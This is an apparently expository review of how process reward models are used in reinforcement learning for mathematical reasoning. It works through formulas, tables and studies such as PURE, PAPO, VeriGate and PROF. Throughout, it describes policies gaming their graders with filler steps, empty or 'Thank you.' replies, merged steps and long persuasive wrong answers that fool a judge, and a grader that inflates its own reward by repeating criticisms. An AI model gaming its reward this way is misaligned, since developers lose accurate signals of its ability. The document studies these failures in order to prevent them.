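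The size of the penalty matters a lot in this test, but the paper describes it in two ways. In the main text, the penalty is the same for every step, while the formula in the appendix multiplies it by the step's position. With that formula, the total penalty grows with the square of the number of steps, so long padding would eventually lower the total score unless the penalty was tiny.

The team also tried normalising the PRM scores as *DeepSeekMath* does. Accuracy was 29.66% after two passes through the data but 12.36% after five. After normalisation, filler that scores below the mean gets a negative score and lowers the sum, but the policy can still raise the sum by padding with steps that score above the mean.

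### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two corrections, which they called Clip and Delta. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score and then caps the result at zero:

$$r'_k = \min(r_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

where $r_k$ is the PRM's score for step k. With a threshold of 0.9, a step that scores 0.95 earns nothing and a filler step that scores 0.15 costs 0.75. This is a constant charge for each step with a cap added, and the cap is essential. Without it, every extra step at 0.95 would earn 0.05, and the policy could still profit by repeating itself.

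The cap also prevents useful steps from receiving a positive reward. A sound solution of thirty steps, each scored 0.85, would lose 1.5 points, while an empty answer would lose none. Under Clip, only the outcome reward can give the model an incentive to attempt the problem.

Delta instead subtracts the next step's score from each step's score. For a solution with K steps,

$$r'_k = \begin{cases} r_k - r_{k+1} & k < K-1 \\ r_k & k = K-1 \\ 0 & k = K \end{cases}$$

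The last step gets no process reward, because the outcome reward already covers it. In the return for step k, nearly everything cancels:

$$(r_k - r_{k+1}) + (r_{k+1} - r_{k+2}) + \dots + (r_{K-2} - r_{K-1}) + r_{K-1} = r_k$$

Each step before the last is therefore credited with its own score plus the outcome reward, regardless of the later steps' scores. The first useful step in the padded answer gets credit for all 19 points under the plain sum, but under Delta it gets 0.95, the same as it would without the padding.

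Although the totals in the table are equal, the policy still gets slightly more credit for adding filler at any point where it could stop. A filler step in the middle of an answer gets a credit of 0.15 plus the outcome reward, whereas a step that ends the answer gets only the outcome reward. The total for the whole answer doesn't rise, because the filler's score also lowers the reward of the step before it. But the algorithm credits a step only with rewards from that step onwards, so this loss doesn't count against the filler.

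Applying Clip first and then Delta removes the incentive. Filler now gets a credit of −0.75, and stopping gets zero. This may be why the combination had the highest greedy accuracy in the experiments, although the differences are small:

| Reward used in training | MATH accuracy, most likely token each time (greedy) | MATH accuracy, random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 24.90 | 16.79 |
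| Outcome reward | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Plus PRM scores, summed | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| Plus PRM scores with Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Plus PRM scores with Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| Plus PRM scores with both | 31.44 | 28.20 |

The row for summed scores shows results from early in training, while the rows below it show results from the end. The PRM did serious harm without the corrections, but with both it added 0.86 points of greedy accuracy, or 43 problems out of 5,000.

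The team repeated the comparison between outcome reward alone and the version with both corrections on five more models of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Across all six models, adding the corrected PRM scores changed greedy accuracy by between −0.42 and +0.86 points, and by +0.36 on average. Accuracy with random sampling improved for every model, by 1.2 points on average. These results are good evidence that the corrections stop the damage, but only weak evidence that the PRM adds much beyond the outcome reward.

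### Rewarding changes in the score

Rewarding differences is a much older idea than language models. Reinforcement learning researchers have long used, and had trouble with, reward shaping, which adds extra rewards to guide a learner towards a distant goal. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) cite a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a program learned to ride a simulated bicycle. It earned reward for riding towards the goal and lost nothing for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point. Filler steps similarly earn reward without bringing the answer any closer.

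Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids the problem. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state s. Moving from state s to state s′ earns an extra reward of

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is a discount on future rewards, equal to 1 in what follows. Riding in a full circle then earns nothing, since every gain in potential is lost again on the way back. They proved that any policy that is optimal with the extra reward is also optimal without it, and the reverse.

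For a written solution, let $\Phi_t$ be the potential after step t, and set the potential at the end of the answer to zero, as the theorem requires when γ is 1. The extra reward credited to step k of an n-step solution is

$$(\Phi_k - \Phi_{k-1}) + \dots + (\Phi_n - \Phi_{n-1}) = -\Phi_{k-1}$$

This depends only on the text before step k, so it can't favour one way of writing the step over another, but it can still speed up learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms, it has the same effect as starting the learner with better initial estimates of future reward.

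Potential-based shaping is guaranteed not to change which policy is best, so it can't be hacked in that sense. For the same reason, it can't train a policy to favor a sound derivation over a lucky guess with the same answer. A developer who wants a PRM to do that has to give up the guarantee.

Delta loses the guarantee of potential-based shaping because it subtracts the next step's score instead of the previous one's, so a step's credit includes its own score. Potential-based shaping also loses this guarantee if the final potential is not set to zero. The credit for step $k$ then becomes $\Phi_n - \Phi_{k-1}$, and the policy earns more by ending on a step with a high score.

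Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, subtract the previous score but credit each step with only its own change. Their scores estimate the chance of success when a separate policy μ, the prover, finishes the solution. In the notation of the previous section, the progress made by step t is

$$A_t^{\mu} = q_t^{\mu} - q_{t-1}^{\mu}$$

and the credit for the step is $q_t^{\pi} + \alpha A_t^{\mu}$, where π is the policy in training and α is a weight. The first part is the ordinary outcome reward, in expectation. If the algorithm also credited the step with all later progress, the changes would cancel as before, leaving only the correctness of the final answer minus a number fixed before the step.

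Using the policy as its own prover adds nothing either, because subtracting the baseline $q_{t-1}^{\pi}$ from the credit leaves $(1+\alpha)(q_t^{\pi} - q_{t-1}^{\pi})$, which is the outcome-reward update multiplied by a constant.

Filler earns nothing under this rule because it doesn't change the prover's chance of success. If we read the scores in the running example as chances of success, the first filler step earns −0.80 because the score drops from 0.95 to 0.15, and the other 94 earn zero.

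Setlur and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover's chance of success rather than the change in it. In several training runs, the policy learned to begin every solution with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". Rephrasing a problem that the prover can solve leaves its chance of success high, so the step gets a high reward without advancing the solution. The policy then usually failed to find better solutions. One of the four outputs printed in the paper ends in the right answer.

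A stronger prover isn't always better. Suppose the policy has a 5% chance of success after one step and a 15% chance after an alternative. If the policy's chance is $q$, a prover that makes $K$ attempts with that policy and keeps a correct one succeeds with probability $1-(1-q)^K$. With four attempts, the chances become 19% and 48%, so the gap widens from 10 to 29 points. With 100 attempts, both chances exceed 99% and the gap almost disappears. A very weak prover also can't distinguish the steps, because it fails after either one. In tests where the scores guided a search for solutions, four attempts worked better than two or 32 for the smallest model.

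For reinforcement learning, the team used Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and the smaller model was the best prover for both policies. Adding progress rewards raised test accuracy by more than 7 points over outcome reward alone, and training reached the same accuracy with about a sixth as many samples. This gain is much larger than the one Gao and colleagues found and is among the better evidence that a process reward can help, though it comes from small models. The prover's estimates came from a learned verifier, so a policy could still learn to produce steps whose progress the verifier overestimates.

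### Scoring a solution by its worst step

Another approach is to stop adding. PURE, whose training run on PRM scores alone appeared in the previous section, comes from Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*. They note that developers who use a PRM to choose among finished solutions often judge each one by its lowest step score, and they apply the same rule in training. If step w has the lowest score, the return for step t is

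$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & t \le w \\ 0 & t > w \end{cases}$$

Each step up to and including the lowest-scoring one gets that lowest score, because the earlier steps led to it. Later steps get zero. Adding steps can't raise the return above the lowest score.

Most training software adds up rewards, so PURE reweights the scores first and then lets the software add them:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

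Steps with low scores get large weights, and as T approaches zero the worst step gets all the weight. PURE uses T = 0.1, which gives a filler step in the padded answer about 3,000 times the weight of a useful step. The reweighted scores then add up to 0.15, the minimum step score. Without the filler, the five useful steps have equal weights and their reweighted scores add up to 0.95.

The paper works through a real nine-step solution with three steps of planning and six of calculation, several of them wrong. PURE's PRM can give negative scores, and it gave them to the wrong steps. Under the sum, the three planning steps received credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while every calculation step received a negative one. Training on this would make the policy plan more and calculate less. With the reweighted scores, all nine credits were negative, and the first wrong step had the lowest, at −0.32.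 (This illustration uses T = 1, so the weighting is gentler than in training.)

The example shows that summing step scores doesn't always lead to padding. Extra steps of any kind raise the total when every score is positive. But if mistakes score below zero, attempting the problem could lower it, so the policy does better with safe steps.

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math models on about 8,000 problems from MATH. The version rewarded with the sum of its step scores collapsed by training step 25, even when the policy also received outcome rewards on some problems. By training step 80, its average over five benchmarks was around 30, down from 39.5 before training. The version rewarded with the minimum step score stayed stable for more than 200 training steps. Some of this difference may come from the size of the rewards, since a sum is much larger than a single minimum and so outweighs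 the outcome reward and the KL penalty more heavily.

The mean doesn't grow just because a solution has more steps, but the policy can still raise it by adding easy steps that dilute a bad score. If one of five steps is wrong and scores 0.15 while the others score 0.95, the mean is 0.79. Adding 95 trivial but correct steps at 0.95 raises the mean to 0.94 without fixing the error, while the minimum stays at 0.15. *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (2026) compares the mean and the minimum on medical exam questions under otherwise identical settings. With the mean, the reward rose to nearly 1.0 while accuracy fell.

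*ScalePRM* (2025) describes the same trick with a PRM that writes out its verdicts. When the average step verdict made up 40% of the process reward, the policy split simple operations into many tiny steps to raise the share that were correct. When a different rule divided the reward by the number of steps, the policy put the whole solution in a single step, since one correct step out of one is a perfect score. The policy writes the markers that separate the steps, so it can manipulate any rule that counts them.

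Li, Wang and colleagues argue in *Step-GRPO* that using the minimum step score puts too much emphasis on detours, where one weak step outweighs an otherwise coherent solution. They compared the minimum, mean and maximum with a weighted average that gives more influence to early and high-scoring steps. Answers grew longer under the first three rules. Under the weighted average, they grew shorter later in training, and accuracy was highest. The maximum barely improved accuracy, which is unsurprising because one good step is enough to earn a high score.

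But the weighted average Li and colleagues use also divides by $\ln(n+e)$, where n is the number of steps. This is a length penalty, and it could explain the shorter answers by itself. It also strongly favors brevity. Five steps at 0.95 score 0.46, while a one-step answer of "Thank you" at 0.95 scores 0.72. Li and colleagues gave correct answers more weight than the PRM reward, which probably protected their runs from this problem.

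### Three ways PURE's policies cheated

Each of the hacks that Cheng and colleagues observed had a different cause, and only one of them came from summing the scores.

In the runs that summed step scores, the policy learned to discuss the problem without solving it. When asked to evaluate a trigonometric expression, it wrote seven steps under headings, recommending identities but never substituting a number. Such general advice contains few errors, so it scores well. When the scores are summed, it also avoids the negative scores that an attempted calculation might bring.

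A different hack appeared when the team changed the baseline. PURE compares each rollout's process reward with those of the other rollouts on the same question. In one version, the algorithm subtracted the others' average reward per step once for every step in the rollout. Suppose the other rollouts each have five steps and a total reward of 0.95, so the average per step is 0.19. A rollout with the same total reward then gets the following advantage at its start:

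| Number of steps | Total reward | Baseline | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.19 | +0.76 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 1.90 | −0.95 |

The policy responded by writing everything as one step. PURE's software starts a new step at each blank line, so the policy stopped leaving blank lines. In one such answer, it calculated the median of a triangle with sides 34, 34 and 32 by assuming a right angle that isn't there, and got √545 instead of the correct length, 30. The PRM then gives the entire solution a single score, which defeats the purpose of using a PRM. The team fixed this with a baseline that doesn't depend on the number of steps.

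In the last and most persistent hack, the policy replied "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or gave an empty answer. This is the tie in the opening table. In practice the policy often settles on the empty reply, just as it settled on a single opening sentence when Tiwari and colleagues trained on the lowest step score from Qwen's PRM.

With the minimum rule and no known answers, this hack began at training step 270. The PRM reward rose while the share of correct answers dropped sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw the hack in every run that relied on the PRM alone. They consider it inevitable with current PRMs, because a PRM reads from left to right and so scores each step without information about whether more will follow. That seems a little too strong, since a PRM that gave its last score after the end-of-answer marker could in principle learn to penalize unfinished solutions, if its training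 data included some.

### Known answers for a tenth of the problems

To fix this, the team added an outcome reward on about 800 randomly chosen problems out of 8,000 and used PRM scores on all 8,000. This run remained stable and gave the best results.

A rough calculation suggests that the known answers reduce the incentive for empty replies without removing it. If the policy solves 70% of problems and a correct answer receives 1 point, an empty reply gives up 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 points of outcome reward on average. It would still get more total reward if its PRM score exceeded a typical solution's lowest score by more than that. The known answers may also help by keeping full solutions likely, so that the policy rarely samples an empty reply and has little chance to learn from it. Even with the mixture, a run on Qwen2.5-7B with doubled process rewards collapsed into repetition at training step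 365.

The paper's headline result is an average of 53.3 on five benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, against 48.3 for the same model trained with outcome rewards on every problem. The gain of 5 points comes almost entirely from one test:

| Benchmark | Outcome reward only | PRM plus a tenth of the answers | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 79.4 | 82.6 | +0.64 |
| Minerva Math | 36.8 | 37.1 | +0.06 |
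| OlympiadBench | 41.8 | 44.1 | +0.46 |
| AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 20.0 | −0.66 |
| AMC 2023 | 60.0 | 82.5 | +4.50 |

AMC 2023 has only 40 questions, so the difference is 33 correct answers against 24. The scores also come from the best checkpoint saved during training. Checkpoints were saved every 50 steps, so there were several chances to get a lucky score on such a small test. The average gain over the other four benchmarks is about 0.6 points.

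The results for the other two models support the method better. On the three larger benchmarks, the combined reward beat outcome reward by an average of 4.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.2 points for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, compared with 1.9 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The PRM-based runs also needed about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500.

However, one row of the Qwen2.5-7B results is probably mislabelled. A separate table, on the choice of T, lists five scores for the combined reward that exactly match those the main table gives for the PRM alone. If the mistake is in the main table, it affects the comparison between using the PRM alone and adding a tenth of the answers.

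## Combining process scores with checked answers, and improving the grader

DeepSeek tried PRMs early in R1's development but abandoned them. Besides hacking and the resources needed for retraining, *DeepSeek-R1* cites two difficulties with the scores themselves. A single step is hard to define in general reasoning, and it is hard to determine whether an intermediate step is correct, because models label steps unreliably and human labelling doesn't scale. DeepSeek found PRMs good at ranking finished answers and useful for guiding a search, but judged their benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning too small to justify the extra computation.

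The account includes no accuracy figures, and DeepSeek adds that its failure doesn't mean PRMs can't produce good reasoning models. DeepSeek also used larger policies than most later experiments. Reinforcement learning didn't meaningfully improve its 7- and 16-billion-parameter policies on AIME, so it moved to policies of up to 671 billion parameters. The training experiments below use policies of 14 billion or fewer. They can show which ways of using a process score fail, but not whether one would have been worth using in a run like R1's.

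Most of these experiments keep the checked answer in the reward and limit what the process score can add. The limits differ in which groups of rollouts they affect:

| How the developer uses the process score | Mixed group | All correct | All wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds it to the outcome reward | Affects every answer | Affects every answer | Affects every answer |
| Multiplies it by the outcome reward | Ranks the correct answers | Ranks every answer | No effect |
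| Normalises it separately among correct answers | Ranks the correct answers | Ranks every answer | No effect |
| Uses it only when every answer fails | No effect | No effect | Ranks every answer |
| Uses it to choose which answers to train on | Affects the choice | No effect | No effect |

### One group under five rules

Suppose a judge scores four answers to one question. A sound correct answer gets 1 and a sloppy correct one gets 0.5. A long, persuasive wrong answer gets 1 by mistake, and an obviously wrong one gets 0. The advantages are:

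| Rule | Correct, sound | Correct, sloppy | Wrong, persuasive | Wrong, obvious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Judge's score only | 0.90 | −0.30 | 0.90 | −1.51 |
| Sum of the two | 1.18 | 0.51 | −0.17 | −1.52 |
| Product of the two | 1.51 | 0.30 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Outcome, plus judge's score normalised among correct answers | 2.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

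With the judge's score alone, training reinforces the persuasive wrong answer as strongly as the sound one and makes the sloppy correct answer less likely. The sum reinforces the sloppy correct answer but barely discourages the persuasive wrong one. It also gives no protection when every answer is wrong. If one of four answers fools the judge and the other three get 0, that answer receives an advantage of 1.73. With the product or the separate normalisation, a wrong answer gains nothing by fooling the judge.

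### Adding the scores

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) averaged each answer's step scores from Qwen's 7B PRM, multiplied the average by 0.8 and added the result to the outcome reward. Compared with using the outcome reward alone, this lowered average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for all three policies, from 37.2% to 35.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, from 49.9% to 47.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 23.6% to 15.7% for Llama-3.2-3B.

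Answers grew longer throughout training, with many repetitive steps. The previous section described this weakness of using the mean step score, which lets easy steps dilute the effect of a bad one. The entropy of the policy's token choices also fell quickly towards zero, so the policy sampled fewer alternatives to the padded answers.

Adding a process reward doesn't always do this. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) describes data-analysis agents trained with the help of a PRM built for that task. They scored 78.73% on one benchmark and 64.84% on another, beating agents trained on outcomes alone on both. Here, entropy fell in the outcome-only run, to about 0.12 after 200 steps, as the reward stopped rising. With process rewards, entropy stayed near 0.18 and the reward kept increasing. A PRM made for the task may have been harder to exploit, but the comparison doesn't test that.

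The rule for combining step scores may also matter, since Cheng and colleagues used the lowest step score in their stable run, which had known answers for a tenth of the problems.

### A rubric judge as the only reward

A rubric judge grades the whole solution, so the policy can't exploit the boundaries between steps, but it can still exploit the judge. In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 20,000 mathematics problems, using OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. The judge received the problem, a reference solution and the policy's answer, and wrote an analysis before grading. It gave 1 for a completely correct solution, 0.5 for a generally correct one with small errors or omissions, and 0 for one that had fatal errors or didn't address the problem.

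With the judge's score as the only reward, accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of 674 competition problems, rose to 44.0% by step 300. Then the answers quickly grew longer and accuracy stopped improving. Sometime after step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, while the reward saturated at 1.0. Answers eventually averaged about 6,500 tokens.

Tan and colleagues propose a feedback loop to explain this. The judge occasionally gives a long wrong answer a good score, and normalisation turns that score into a positive advantage, as in the second row of the table above. The policy then produces more such answers, which gives the judge more chances to make the same mistake.

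After the collapse, the policy sometimes solved a different problem from the one it was given. Asked to find all positive integers n such that n² + 1 divides n! + 1, it worked on the problem for 1,500 to 2,000 tokens in each of three samples, then switched to an unrelated exercise about two perpendicular vectors. It solved t − 2 = 0 and gave 2 as the final answer. The correct answer is n = 1, which the outcome-trained policy found in all three samples with about half as many tokens. On an easier problem, the policy trained on the judge's score was still correct every time, but its answers were about three times as long.

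The collapse happened even though the rubric assigns 0 to a solution that doesn't address the problem and the judge had a reference solution for comparison. Two details of the set-up may have made it more likely. The run had no KL penalty, so nothing in the reward held the policy near its starting point. The judge could also process at most 8,192 tokens, the same as the maximum answer length, so the longest answers couldn't fit alongside the problem and the reference solution. It would be useful to know how the judge scored those answers.

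The judge did well in an ordinary accuracy test. Three people graded 500 answers to MATH-500 problems with the same rubric, and the judge matched their majority verdict on 91.2% of the answers and on 94.6% of the 332 correct ones. But those answers came from the untrained policy, so the agreement is weak evidence of the judge's accuracy on text from later in training.

### Multiplying, or scoring only the correct answers

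Multiplying the judge's score by the outcome reward prevented the collapse, because a wrong answer always earned zero. But it hardly improved accuracy. The best result on OlympiadBench was 46.7%, compared with 46.3% for the outcome reward alone.

Tan and colleagues' own method, PAPO, calculates two advantages and adds them. The first is the ordinary outcome advantage over the whole group. The second uses only the set C of correct answers:

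$$A_{\text{proc},i} = \frac{r_i^{\text{proc}} - \mathrm{mean}_C(r^{\text{proc}})}{\mathrm{std}_C(r^{\text{proc}})}$$

PAPO's process term is zero for wrong answers, and for every answer when fewer than two are correct. PAPO reached 51.3% on OlympiadBench. The outcome-only run peaked at 46.3% and then declined to 43.0%, ending 8.3 points below PAPO.

Tan and colleagues attribute much of this gain to groups in which every answer is correct. With the outcome reward alone, the share of answers with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% during training, while PAPO kept it at about 44%. This can't be the whole explanation, because multiplication produces the same advantages in an all-correct group. With judge scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0.5, both methods give 0.58 to the first three answers and −1.73 to the last. Normalisation magnifies any difference between scores unless they are exactly equal,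 whereas Tan and colleagues write that under multiplication such groups have almost no advantage when the scores are similar.

By the formulas, the two methods differ only in mixed groups. In the worked example, the gap between the sound and sloppy answers is 2.00 with PAPO and 1.21 with multiplication. PAPO's updates are also larger. Its squared advantages sum to the group size plus the number of correct answers, which is 6 in the example, compared with 4 for the other rules.

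Larger updates alone don't explain the improvement either, because Tan and colleagues ran controls that replaced the judge's score with something else:

| Added signal | Best accuracy on OlympiadBench | Accuracy at step 1,090 |
|---|---|---|
| None (outcome reward only) | 45.0 | 43.0 |
| Judge's score, among correct answers | 50.0 | 49.7 |
| Random score with three levels, among correct answers | 42.4 | 37.4 |
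| Answer length, among correct answers | 47.0 | 40.5 |
| Answer length, over the whole group | 43.1 | 1.7 |

Random scores made the policy worse than no added signal, so the content of the judge's scores matters. The last two rows are the best evidence for restricting a process reward to correct answers. Both runs rewarded length, but accuracy collapsed only when wrong answers could also earn the reward.

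Even so, rewarding length among correct answers eventually reduced accuracy below the outcome-only level. Under PAPO, a policy can't increase its reward with a wrong answer that the judge scores highly, but it can still do so by making a correct answer look more rigorous than it is. PAPO's answers grew to about 4,600 tokens. Some of the extra text was probably useful. On OlympiadBench problems that both policies solved, 47.7% of PAPO's answers included an explicit check of the result, compared with 22.7% of the outcome-trained policy's answers.

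In five model configurations with 3 to 14 billion parameters, each run three times, PAPO raised the average score on four mathematics benchmarks by 2.1 to 4.9 points. It is less clear whether PAPO would work with a step-level PRM. Such a PRM usually has no reference solution, and its scores also need an aggregation rule, which the policy may be able to exploit even among correct answers.

### Using a PRM only when every answer fails

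PAPO adds nothing when every answer in a group is wrong, which is common. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct got every sampled answer wrong on 45.6% of MATH prompts. After one pass through the data with GRPO, the figure was still 39.9%. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses a PRM only in these groups, and trains with ordinary GRPO when the answers are mixed.

In an all-wrong group, their method credits step j of answer i with the sum of its own PRM score and all later ones, and then normalises these sums over every step in the group:

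$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}, \qquad A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j} - \bar{c}}{\sigma(c)}$$

where $S_i$ is the number of steps. Since the scores are positive, this brings back some of the incentive to pad. Take two wrong answers, one with two steps and one with four, where every step scores 0.5. The two-step answer gets advantages of −0.16 and −1.09. The four-step answer gets 1.72, 0.78, −0.16 and −1.09. The first step of the longer answer receives a strong push up simply because more steps follow it.

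Agrawal and colleagues prove that the advantages don't change if a trick raises or rescales all the values of c on a question equally. The proof is correct, but it doesn't cover a style that adds the same bonus to every step. Such a style raises c more at the start of a long answer than at the start of a short one, so it changes the advantages. GRPO with the lowest step score is similarly unaffected by shifting or rescaling the step scores, yet policies trained that way still collapsed into empty answers.

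The ablations for the 1.5B policy show how much the restriction to failed groups helps. These are averages of the published scores on six benchmarks:

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 24.8 |
| Product of the step scores only | 10.0 |
| Product of the step scores, only when every answer fails | 26.7 |
| Summed step scores only | 21.7 |
| Summed step scores, only when every answer fails (VeriGate) | 27.8 |

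When the reward was the product, restricting the PRM to failed groups turned a loss of almost 15 points into a gain of about 2. With that restriction, the choice between the product and the sums made a difference of only 1.1 points. Another ablation kept the PRM active on every question and added the outcome reward to each step's score. Giving the outcome more weight brought no consistent improvement. This is a poor test of adding rewards in general, because the outcome reward is added once per step, so correct answers with more steps get more of it.

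The paper's headline gains of about 20% for the 1.5B policy and 12% for the 7B policy are averages of the relative improvements on each benchmark. In percentage points, the average gains are 3.0 and 1.6. The 7B policy's AIME accuracy rose from 6.67% to 10.00% because it solved three problems instead of two, and that one extra problem accounts for about 8 of the 12 points in its headline gain.

The limits on answer length also make this a weak test of padding. In training, the 1.5B policy could write at most 512 tokens and the 7B policy at most 2,048, so neither had much room to raise its summed rewards by padding its answers.

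Agrawal and colleagues also scored answers with the PRM from *Math-Shepherd*, which was not used in training. The policy trained on the product of scores from Qwen's PRM averaged 0.51 with that PRM but only 0.03 with *Math-Shepherd*'s. VeriGate's averages were 0.20 and 0.14. This is good evidence that the product-trained policy had learned to score well with Qwen's PRM in particular, but weaker evidence that VeriGate improved reasoning, since fewer than 2% of the answers were correct under either method.

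### Filtering the training data

PROF, a method from Ye and colleagues, samples more answers than it needs and uses the PRM's scores only to choose which ones to train on. If the policy generates eight answers, six correct and two wrong, and PROF keeps four, it keeps both wrong answers and the two correct ones with the highest average step scores. GRPO then computes the advantages from the outcome rewards alone.

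A correct answer with a low PRM score therefore gets no update, whereas under PAPO a low score could make that answer less likely. Once an answer passes the filter, the size of its score no longer matters. To prevent two known ways of gaming the PRM, PROF subtracts a penalty from the average score if an answer has only one step or too many. The policy can still drift towards a style that the PRM scores highly, because answers in that style are more likely to pass the filter, but training reinforces only answers that the outcome reward marks correct.

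There are two versions. One filters only the correct answers by score and picks the wrong ones at random, while the other also keeps the wrong answers with the lowest scores. Average accuracy on the five benchmarks was:

| Policy | Outcome reward only | Filter correct answers | Filter both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6 | 25.4 | 22.7 |

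Filtering only the correct answers improved all three policies by 0.7 to 3.0 points. Random filtering that kept the same balance of correct and wrong answers was only slightly better than ordinary GRPO, so most of the gain seems to come from the PRM. The 7B policy still reached 51.0% when Qwen's PRM was replaced with Skywork's 1.5B model, which Tiwari and colleagues had easily fooled. A weak PRM apparently does little harm when it is used only to choose among correct answers.

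PROF's filter seems to have only a modest effect on reasoning quality. Before training, Anthropic's model Claude found flawed reasoning in 26.28% of the 7B policy's correct answers. Discarding the half with the lowest PRM scores removed 65.88% of the flawed ones, compared with about 50% if half were discarded at random. After training, Claude found flaws in 8% of the correct test answers from the outcome-only policy and 6% of those from the PROF policy. Flawed reasoning therefore seems to have fallen much more after training on outcome rewards alone than it fell further with the filter, though the figures from before and after training cover different problems and aren't strictly comparable.

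PROF also uses more compute, because the policy has to generate answers that training never uses. Ye and colleagues found that PROF still produced a larger gain than ordinary GRPO at equal estimated compute.

### Retraining the grader during the run

All the PRMs above stay fixed while the policy changes, so any exploit the policy finds keeps working. A developer could collect new step labels during the run, but DeepSeek wanted to avoid that expense. PRIME, a 2025 method, retrains its PRM alongside the policy, using only the checks on final answers.

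It relies on a result from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024). The PRM is a language model $\pi_\phi$, and its score for step k is

$$r_k = \log \frac{\pi_\phi(s_k \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{k-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_k \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{k-1})}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model. A step that $\pi_\phi$ considers twice as likely as the reference model does scores log 2, or about 0.69, and one it considers half as likely scores −0.69. These scores add up to the log ratio for the whole answer. A developer can therefore train the total to be high for correct answers and low for wrong ones, and read off the step scores without labelling any steps. In the paper's experiments on MATH, adding step labels from *Math-Shepherd* brought no further improvement.

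Retraining makes it harder for the policy to keep exploiting an outdated grader. If the policy starts filling wrong answers with a phrase the PRM scores highly, those answers become training examples labeled "wrong", and the phrase should stop earning high scores. But the PRM learns which steps tend to accompany correct answers, not which steps are valid, so a miracle step that reliably precedes the right answer could earn a high score. Ye and colleagues make a related objection, that PRMs trained together with the policy in this way lack accurate process scores. The method also needs checked answers throughout, so it can't replace them.

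### Judges that reason before grading

Another approach is to have the grader write out its reasoning before scoring. Liu and colleagues conclude from existing comparisons that such graders are typically better at choosing among finished answers than graders built on the same model but trained to output only a number. They find the advantage of step-level scores less clear in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards sometimes do better. They also warn that a grader's accuracy on a benchmark may not predict how useful it is in training.

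In the PAPO experiments, the judge that the policy fooled completely had written an analysis before every grade, so reasoning before grading doesn't prevent hacking. But with PAPO's rule protecting against hacking, replacing the 20-billion-parameter judge with a 120-billion-parameter one, and the three-level rubric with a five-level one, raised accuracy on OlympiadBench from 51.3% to 54.7%. Since Tan and colleagues changed both at once, we can't tell which mattered more. The larger judge ran on eight high-end GPUs and graded about 9.4 answers per second. At that rate, grading all 1,024 answers in a training step would take almost two minutes, although PAPO needs grades only for the correct ones.

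Developers can also train the grader by reinforcement learning, but it can then hack its own reward. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a grader that earned a process reward when its written criticisms matched those of human reviewers. The first version of this reward measured the share of human criticisms that the grader found, and the grader learned to write too many criticisms. The next version also took account of how many of the grader's criticisms were right. Later in training, the grader repeated identical criticisms, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The new measure didn't stop this, presumably because copies of a correct criticism are also correct. The team then told the model that compared the criticisms to check for repetition first.

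DeepSeek addressed a different weakness when it trained DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that writes mathematical proofs. Tan and colleagues adapted that model's grading standard for their rubric. Proofs often have no final answer to check, so the reward has to come from a verifier, a model that lists a proof's faults and then grades it. If the verifier is rewarded only for the right grade, it can correctly give a flawed proof a low grade but invent the faults it lists. DeepSeek therefore trained a second grader to check whether the listed faults are real and justify the grade, and made the result part of the verifier's reward. This removes the reward for invented faults. It does less about faults the verifier misses, because the second grader examines the verifier's list, which may be empty when a proof's gap is well hidden.

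### Removing misleading features from a PRM

Instead of retraining a PRM, Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Reward Adjustment*, try to remove its response to features that have nothing to do with correctness, such as stock phrases or the length of a step. Their method has three stages:

1. They train sparse autoencoders on the PRM's internal activity. These are small networks that break the activity down into many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time.
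2. They label wrong steps with high scores as hacked and look for features whose average activity differs clearly between hacked steps and all the others.
3. When scoring a new step, they replace the activity of each suspect feature with a range of typical values, recalculate the score each time and average the results, giving common values more weight.

The averaged score no longer depends on how active the suspect feature was in that step. With two PRMs and three policies, this raised average accuracy from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Changing randomly chosen features had almost no effect on the scores, so the choice of features matters.

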